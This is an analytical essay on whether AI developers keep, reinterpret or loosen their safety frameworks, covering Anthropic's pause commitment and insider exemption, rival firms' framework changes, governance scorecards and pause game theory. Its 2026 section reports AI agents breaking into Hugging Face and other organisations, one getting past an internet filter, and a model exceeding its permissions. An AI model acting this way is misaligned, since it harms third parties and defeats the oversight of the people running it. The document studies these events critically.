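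In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tom Tyler and Steven Blader surveyed corporate bankers and a broader group of American employees. They compared whether employees follow rules because they might be caught and punished or because they consider the rules legitimate and in line with their own values. Both mattered, but legitimacy and shared values explained more of the difference between employees. Employees were also more likely to see the rules as legitimate when they thought the company's procedures were fair.

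Linda Treviño and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies for *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999). Programmes that employees saw as built around shared values had the best results, such as less observed misconduct and more willingness to report it. Programmes seen as aimed at detecting and punishing violations also helped, but less. Results were worse when employees thought a programme existed mainly to protect top management from blame.

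The laboratory and survey findings conflict over whether control does harm. In the first experiment it lowered most people's effort, while in both surveys it was associated with somewhat better conduct. The different settings may explain much of the conflict. A student in a laboratory faces one stranger who could have chosen to trust her, while an employee expects rules at work and may be glad that they also bind her colleagues. The surveys also record what people believe at only one moment, so the association may arise because employees who already behave well think better of their employer's rules.

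Research on dangerous industries deals more directly with rules that don't fit the work. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review by Andrew Hale and David Borys, describes two views of safety rules. The first is that experts work out the safe method in advance, and any departure from it is an error that managers should prevent. The second is that no rulebook can foresee every situation, so skilled workers have to adapt the rules, and a departure may be evidence that the rule is wrong. Hale and Borys want to combine the strengths of both by having managers monitor how people use the rules, provide a proper process for exceptions and revise rules that repeatedly fail. Their review gives no single estimate of how many accidents this would prevent.

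None of these studies covered AI developers. Legitimacy and shared values should matter even more at Anthropic than in an ordinary firm, because so many of its staff joined out of concern about AI risks. If those staff came to see the policy as public relations, the company would lose what Treviño and colleagues found to be the most effective kind of support. The distrust explanation fits Anthropic less well, because its leaders imposed the pause commitment on themselves as well as on their staff.

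### Four shortfalls at Anthropic

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old rules and disclosed four cases in which it had not followed them to the letter.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Testers finished three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time improved the tests | Extended the interval to six months |
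| Staff replaced the test tasks named in the policy without amending it | The old policy was unclear about whether this required an amendment, and the new tasks were better | Clarified the wording |
| Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Began tracking such gaps |
| In one area, staff did not design the tests to establish the sixfold scaling margin in the policy | No existing technique could establish it with confidence | Replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts |

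Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance.

The three-day delay was an open breach, but a harmless one if Anthropic is right about the tests. Under a looser deadline, the team would presumably have finished on the same day without being late. The rule's rigidity probably did more damage when staff met the deadline. Anthropic writes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that the three-month interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. If so, the rule encouraged staff to follow its wording but not its purpose, and a perfect record of punctuality would have been less informative to readers despite looking better.

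The scaling margin was a different problem, because Anthropic had promised something nobody knew how to deliver. Loosening the rule removed the breach, but Anthropic still could not say how far its models were from danger. If the rule had never required a margin, outsiders might never have learned this.

The policy's rigidity does not explain the weak tests. Having a model reason step by step before answering was standard by 2024, and a more flexible policy would not have made anyone more likely to do it. This shortfall supports Anthropic's conclusion about tracking but not its conclusion about flexibility.

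The replaced tasks are harder to judge. The new tests may well have been better, as Anthropic believes, and it would be silly to keep bad tests just because a policy names them. But Anthropic decided that the policy could be read this way after its own staff had already acted on that reading. All four cases come from a company's review of itself, which cannot show what the company missed or chose to leave out.

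### The insider exemption

Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated ASL-3 on 22 May. The standard was meant to protect model weights against thieves, including some of the company's own employees. Before the change, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded every "sophisticated insider", and defined the term by access:

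- a basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, and ASL-3 still had to protect against such a person;
- a sophisticated insider has continuing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, and ASL-3 no longer had to.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that ASL-3 was meant to stop large numbers of amateurs from getting unrestricted help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than by stealing the model's weights. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate research, but Anthropic wrote that the main danger there was the AI system itself sabotaging the company from inside.

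The day after ASL-3 took effect, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change, writing that Anthropic had lowered the bar "at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many employees the exemption covered or explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. If that meant any employee who could work with the weights directly, the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff. The change could also weaken the defence against outsiders, since criminal groups often get into a company by hacking an employee and using their access.

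Greenblatt also suspected an earlier breach. Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard as soon as it could not rule out that a model needed it, so it may have been in breach before 14 May if its security met the new standard but not the old one. He acknowledged that Anthropic could have an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep or a late security review that found a problem. He did not think the immediate danger was great, and thought most other developers had worse policies. In the changelog, Anthropic explained the exemption but did not say whether its security would have met the old standard.

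Karnofsky's essay provides some evidence about the cause. He recalls that some staff thought ASL-3 required protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its limit on outgoing data. The amendment adopted the lower standard. Under the stricter reading, Anthropic would have needed interim measures that gave the same protection. If it could not find any, its policy required it to delete the weights.

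The rigidity of the rule probably contributed to the exemption. Anthropic could not meet the most demanding reading of the rule, and it faced a severe consequence on a date set by its own model release. That does not make the exemption wrong, and the reasons for it could have been just as good six months earlier. But Anthropic made the change when it had the most to gain from it, and readers could not check whether it would have reached the same conclusion if nothing had been at stake.

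In a less noticed amendment about six weeks earlier, version 2.1, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, calling this "unnecessary complexity". It recorded the decision in the changelog, but according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the main page listing the policy's versions did not highlight it. A spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change its policy at any time, pointing to the requirement for board approval.

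### Who counts as an insider

The new definition led to a dispute over its meaning. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and ASL-3 still required protection against theft by "corporate espionage teams". Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that a senior executive at one of those companies could order such a team to take the weights from machines the company already controlled, and that Anthropic was therefore probably in breach.

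Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in every cloud environment and made no exceptions for partners. Karnofsky replied that the policy did not cover theft by people with authorised access at a partner company, because they counted as insiders too. Habryka said he had asked roughly five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none had read "insider" that way. He estimated that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

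The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data centre technician might have without being authorised to access the weights themselves. When pressed, Karnofsky said that he had been thinking of authorised access and, even after asking around, was not sure why the footnote used the other phrase. Habryka concluded that technicians and managers without authorisation were not exempt, so his original accusation stood. Another participant answered that well-built cloud systems prevent a provider's staff from reading customers' data, even if they have physical access to the building. Habryka thought a skilled team could still get around these protections.

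The dispute ended without a ruling, since nobody outside Anthropic had the power to give one. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer wherever the text is unintentionally ambiguous, and tries to clarify it in the next update. Neither man thought the theft likely. Habryka mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt the theft within a year at about 6%, and had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious.

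Karnofsky took the argument as further evidence that a policy should not contain so much specific detail, because nobody can predict which details will matter. Habryka thought Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining its terms properly. Both have a point. If Anthropic had promised only "appropriate security", it would have had nothing to reinterpret, but Habryka would have had no basis for asking which thieves the company could stop. The uncertainty about who could reach the weights would have existed under any wording, and the detail exposed it.

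### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects alleged lapses at three other developers. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stronger rules, so she is arguing a case against the companies, although she also reports their answers.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for any model with that rating. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it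 had no robust way to test for. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found no ambiguity in the text.

A fixed link between a threshold and a safeguard may have caused trouble in this case. A model that cannot act independently for long plausibly needs less protection against misalignment, but the framework, as the critics read it, had no exception for such a model. OpenAI could have amended the rule openly. Instead, it read the rule as containing an exception that depended on an ability it could not reliably measure, so outsiders could not check whether the exception applied.

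Google's rule was looser. The company promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe.

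A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If that is right, Google's first answer was wrong. If Google did carry out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test and only failed to report the results. Either way, the cause was vague wording rather than rigidity. The words "meaningful" and "material" left the decision to Google, which made a convenient reading possible.

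In 2025 Google took weeks to publish a safety report for its leading model, and the first version contained little detail, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The same article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. That cut would not by itself break a rule that set no minimum testing time.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, first lapsed by not having a finished safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 that was largely placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. A rigid rule cannot explain this delay, since xAI had not yet written its rules.

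The August version set an unusually precise limit by barring xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks than when it only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

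xAI put itself in this position, since it had chosen the number only a week before. The number made the contradiction obvious to anyone who compared the two figures. If xAI had promised only "acceptable honesty", it could have released the same model without embarrassment. The later score of 49% may reflect real improvement or work aimed at this particular test. We cannot tell which from one result near the limit, though a series of models that all scored just below it would be suspicious.

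### Reporting a suspected breach

Outsiders found most of these problems by comparing published documents. They could not have found weak tests or unlocked systems that way, so a developer also depends on employees to notice such problems and speak up.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, employees could report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate reports and correct any breach it confirmed. The officer had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk, but could leave minor ones for a quarterly summary. Employees could take complaints about the officer's conduct to one or more board members. Anthropic also promised to publish information about reported breaches periodically, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety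 concerns in public.

This procedure suits open breaches, where the main question is what happened, better than convenient readings of a rule. The officer who received reports also approved deployments and decided what ambiguous passages meant, so an employee who objected to a reading might have to complain to the person who had adopted it. The employee could reach the board by calling the reading misconduct, but that would be a serious step to take over what may be an honest disagreement.

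Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An informal question is easier to raise than an accusation, and it gives the company an early sign that people do not understand a rule. If the results of Treviño and colleagues apply here, staff's use of these channels will also depend on what they think the policy is for.

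Employees also need to be able to recognise a breach of the rule. Greenblatt pointed out that one of the easiest ways for security-aware employees to judge their company's security is to ask how easily they could steal the model weights themselves. Before May 2025, an engineer who realised she could copy the weights had probably found a violation of the standard. Since then, this has not been a violation if her job gives her access to the systems that process the weights.

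## How commitments change under competition and after incidents

Employees can hold a company to a rule only while the rule is in force. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have loosened parts of their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also let their competitors' conduct affect their own requirements. In the second half of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for weeks.

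### What Anthropic removed and kept

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its RSP when it issued version 3.0 in February 2026. Several of the other main changes, which GovAI lists, turned a requirement on Anthropic into a recommendation to the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if it can't put the required safeguards in place | Anthropic delays only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures |
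| Current weapons safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at a later threshold | Recommended to the industry |
| Automated research | A written case on misalignment once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold, where the written case is a recommendation |
| Future safeguards | Outlined for two levels beyond current models | Outlined for one level |

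Anthropic gave up its promise of stronger protection later, but it did not weaken the safeguards on the models it was already selling. It also promised a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a clearly better safeguard at a similar cost. GovAI was less worried than other critics about losing the pause commitment, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

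- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

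This leaves a large gap. If Anthropic and three competitors reach this level within a few months of one another and one competitor is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet a promise would matter most in this situation. The second promise is also fragile because it requires every competitor to meet the standard. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all four would meet it only 41% of the time.

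In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it, and that this had been true under version 3.0 as well. Any company is free to pause its own work, so the clarification gave outsiders nothing new to hold Anthropic to. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. GovAI found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause under version 3.0 if it failed to keep even its unconditional promises.

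### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that its original policy would push the company to build safeguards and lead competitors to adopt similar rules. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

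Anthropic thinks the first two hopes largely came true, but the other two mostly did not. In the zone of ambiguity, the company had no decisive evidence to show anyone. The American government turned its attention to competitiveness and economic growth. The safeguards that Anthropic had sketched for higher levels still looked impossible for one company to implement alone.

Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment by defining the ASL-4 safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI thinks that openly dropping the promise was also better than two other options. Anthropic could have paused when the commitment required it and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise in writing and then invoked an escape clause. The escape clause would have given it a reason to argue that its own model added little to the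 danger even when it added a lot.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it.

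That argument is about an expensive pause in the future. Anthropic also dropped a much less demanding obligation that was close to applying. Two weeks after concluding, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it removed the threshold and the duty to explain how it had dealt with misalignment once a model crossed it. Competition can hardly explain this change, because the duty was to write a report and Anthropic had just written one for that model. The company may have wanted one useful threshold in place of two unclear ones, and its new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. But the change removed the point at which outsiders could expect that explanation.

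GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real but disagrees with some of Anthropic's conclusions. It argues that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted the joint action that Anthropic says is missing. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the danger too high but defends going ahead will not have the same effect. GovAI also argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. The company could also, with little downside, have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level.

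### Safeguards that depend on competitors

An escape clause lets a developer depart from a commitment under conditions stated in advance. Karnofsky recommended such clauses in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a clause, a developer could reserve the right to abandon its commitments if someone who had made none was close to building a more capable model.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy had always contained language of this kind. This is true of later versions but overstates what the first one allowed. According to GovAI, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic extended the clause to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It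 also promised to press the American government to regulate if it used the clause. The pause commitment had therefore been subject to a condition, stated in a footnote, for some time.

Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's default from strong safeguards, which it could lower if a competitor was careless, to weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors are careful or if it is far ahead. The default matters because developers know little about one another's safeguards, and when they are unsure they will tend to keep it. With perfect information, the two arrangements might lead to similar decisions.

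When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would judge most of this itself, and outsiders could most easily hold it to the promise of a public announcement.

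Google DeepMind made a similar change later that year, in the third version of its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that the company may now justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. The study found no such provision in the second version.

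Judging a new model's risk against that of models already available can gradually weaken everyone's standards, even if each developer does it honestly. Suppose every developer will release a model that is 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. No single release looks alarming, but after seven of them the accepted risk has almost doubled. A developer that compared each new model with a fixed standard would notice the change.

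Stelling and colleagues also compared the wording of Google DeepMind's second and third versions, and of xAI's February 2025 draft and August 2025 final text.

| Rule | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind's written case for a model's safety | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
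| xAI's reports to law enforcement | xAI would notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI's use of outside testers | Outsiders would test its safeguards | "we may also provide" vetted outsiders with unredacted publications |

Most of these changes made promised actions optional. They may not have affected what the companies did, and the old wording may have been badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had learned something or had just loosened its commitments. The comparison covers the only two developers that revised their frameworks during the study's main period, and one of the earlier texts was a draft.

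The timing of xAI's decision to drop specific thresholds for dangerous abilities from its safety framework makes the change more suspicious. The thresholds were in the February draft. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills, and in August it published the final framework without them.

Google DeepMind removed the figure from its automated-research threshold, while Anthropic made its own threshold more exact in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic had already removed the pause commitment that might have applied once a model crossed that threshold. A developer probably finds it easier to define a threshold precisely when less depends on whether a model has crossed it.

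### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a developer identifies risks, measures them, reduces them and governs itself, and the four areas count equally. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

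The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Most developers, for instance, had no executive in charge of risk.

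These figures don't show whether hard rules make a developer safer. The researchers gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", so a high score partly measures hardness itself. They read the frameworks but did not assess conduct, and they note that a company could score well on a threshold it had set far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

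On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Those companies may have better practices that the leading developers could learn from. They may also, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, find it easier to publish bold promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic received the highest score in the study, 34%, for version 2.2 of its safety policy, which it later replaced.

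A second assessment came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents but also on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

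Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. Axios noted that several reviewers were prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Their outlook could easily have affected the grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing old and new documents. The grades are a poor guide to those commitments, because Anthropic came first a few months after dropping its own.

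Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed about their conduct under the White House commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the market rewards anyway. Only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, while those that signed in the second round, two months later, averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies were doing before they signed.

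Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. Two researchers working separately agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgements, and the team settled the rest by discussion. A company judging its own compliance faces the same ambiguity and has an incentive to find that it complied.

### Pausing or racing

Whether conditional promises can slow a race depends on what the competitors want. Suppose developers A and B must each choose to pause or race. Each cell below shows the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

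**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A conditional promise can solve this. If A pauses only when B does, and B knows it, B has to choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a joint race worth 1, so B pauses. An unconditional promise by A would work worse, because B could then race and get 4.

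The promise also works only if A can see what B is doing. Suppose B agrees to pause but secretly races. With probability d, A discovers this and races too, which leaves B with 1. Otherwise B gets 4. Cheating therefore gives B 4 − 3d on average, while honesty gives 3, so B stays honest if d is greater than one third. Inspection has to be better when a developer could gain more by getting ahead. If racing alone gave B 10 instead of 4, cheating would give 10 − 9d on average, and A would need to catch B more than about 78% of the time.

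Now suppose B prefers a joint race to a joint pause, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. A's preferences stay the same.

**A determined racer**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

A's conditional promise now achieves nothing, because B prefers a joint race, worth 2, to a joint pause, worth 1. B therefore races, and perfect inspection would only confirm that it was racing. The promise can work only if B's preferences change or someone penalizes racing. A fine of more than 1 would be enough, since it would make a joint race worth less to B than a joint pause.

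Karnofsky does not think AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma today. If some of them would rather race together than pause together, they would decline an offer from Anthropic to pause if they did too. This is a strong reason to expect little from Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which mostly depend on competitors wanting to be safe.

The opposing view is that most developers would accept a joint pause if they trusted one another. Anthropic's description of a collective action problem, which GovAI accepts, fits this view. Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also objected to treating political will as fixed. One argued that leading developers help to create it, and that Anthropic should loudly tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. In terms of the tables, a company that publicly stopped work might persuade B that the danger is real, and so make B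 willing to pause even if it had been determined to race. Defenders of the new policy replied that support for slowing AI had fallen well short of their hopes.

The tables include only two developers, but in reality there are more, and one determined racer among five may be enough to keep the others racing. The payoffs also count only what the companies themselves gain or lose, so a race that suits both companies could still be terrible for everyone else.

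### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the consequences. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. It also decided to rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported that month. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

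A second round followed on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a wider pause covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

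OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Between these events, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, before announcing a 14-day waiting period. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

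These statements are weak evidence about which table is more accurate. In both tables, a developer gains when its competitor pauses, so even a developer determined to race would have reason to praise restraint. The promise to admit evaluators is more informative, because it requires a sacrifice and would help competitors detect cheating. Players in a prisoner's dilemma lack that kind of check, though it would do little by itself against a developer determined to race.

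Incidents can slow even a determined racer by making racing less worthwhile. Suppose a break-in makes racing worth 1.5 less to B, through extra security work, angry customers and official investigations. A joint race is then worth 0.5 to B, less than the 1 it gets from a joint pause, so A's conditional promise begins to work. If racing is worth 3.5 less, B does better to pause whatever A does. Once B has repaired its systems, racing becomes more worthwhile again and B goes back to it. The two-week pause in August fits this pattern, though it would also fit a company that sincerely wanted to be safe and thought it had fixed the problem.

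The order of events suggests that incidents did more than written rules to produce these pauses. Anthropic paused some of its training after it had dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its rules because of what its agents had done. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It still began offering the model to customers two days later, but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

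The written rules probably still contributed. In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level in its own framework. The pause came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell how the company would have applied the same rule without a recent attack. Internal testing also led OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers. A company without a framework might have had neither the tests nor anyone with the authority to act on the results.

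ASL-3 is the better example of a rule working before an incident. Anthropic built those safeguards before anyone was known to have used its models to make a weapon, and Karnofsky credits the RSP with much of the effort. But the safeguards were affordable and let the company keep selling its models. The 2026 pauses interrupted the work, and most of them came after something had visibly gone wrong. Developers that stop only after an incident can learn from a break-in at another company, but they would have no such chance if the first incident were the release of a biological weapon.

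## What happens when a defended rule is withdrawn

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 through a procedure its own policy allowed. Several of its sharpest critics thought the promise was unworkable and agreed that it had to be dropped. They were still angry, because Anthropic staff had earlier told doubters to take the promise seriously. This is probably the best-documented case of an AI developer defending a rule in public and later giving it up.

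### How public defence affects a rule's standing

Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, and a safety framework could have any of them:

- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. A bank that uses Claude may welcome the framework because it reassures the bank's auditors.
- Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the rule is right. A safety researcher may think that anyone who builds dangerous technology ought to bind themselves in advance.
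- Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People stop asking whether a developer needs a framework, much as nobody asks whether a company needs accounts.

A company can strengthen the first two by explaining its rule well. Explanation helps less with the third, since people hardly take a rule for granted while staff are still defending it. If the company withdraws the rule, the bank loses little as long as the existing safeguards stay in place, but the researcher loses the reason for approving of the company, which was that it had bound itself.

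Defence can also backfire. *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (Ashforth and Gibbs, 1990) argues that organisations under suspicion have the strongest reason to advertise their good character. Audiences know this and discount what they hear, so the organisation protests harder and looks worse. The paper describes clumsy organisations that are heavy-handed with critics, nervous ones that can't tolerate questions, and overacting ones that exaggerate their virtues. It also distinguishes symbolic defence, such as declarations, from substantive change in what the organisation does. Both works are theoretical, so they suggest what to look for in Anthropic's case but don't establish that these things happened.

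### What the policy said

Anthropic's 2023 policy prominently included a commitment to pause the scaling of its models "and/or" delay their deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. In the same document, Anthropic warned that the higher levels described systems nobody had yet built, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy, Anthropic explained that its board could approve changes. Careful readers of these documents could see that the policy might change.

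Readers could not tell how far the policy might change. One pointed out in 2023 that "and/or" might let the company delay a release while it went on training bigger models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, replied that training and deployment had separate conditions. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded in 2026 that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which includes Thomas's remarks, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds that the first version had implied a higher bar for altering commitments than Anthropic later applied.

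In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "always intended" it to be a living document. One critic objected that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the link between thresholds and pauses. Karnofsky answered that other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he had expected the same of this one. A right to amend a policy normally includes a right to amend its central clause, but few people would read "we will update this as we learn" as a warning that that clause might be removed.

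### What Anthropic and its staff told others

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. When it loosened the policy in October 2024, it described the new version as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

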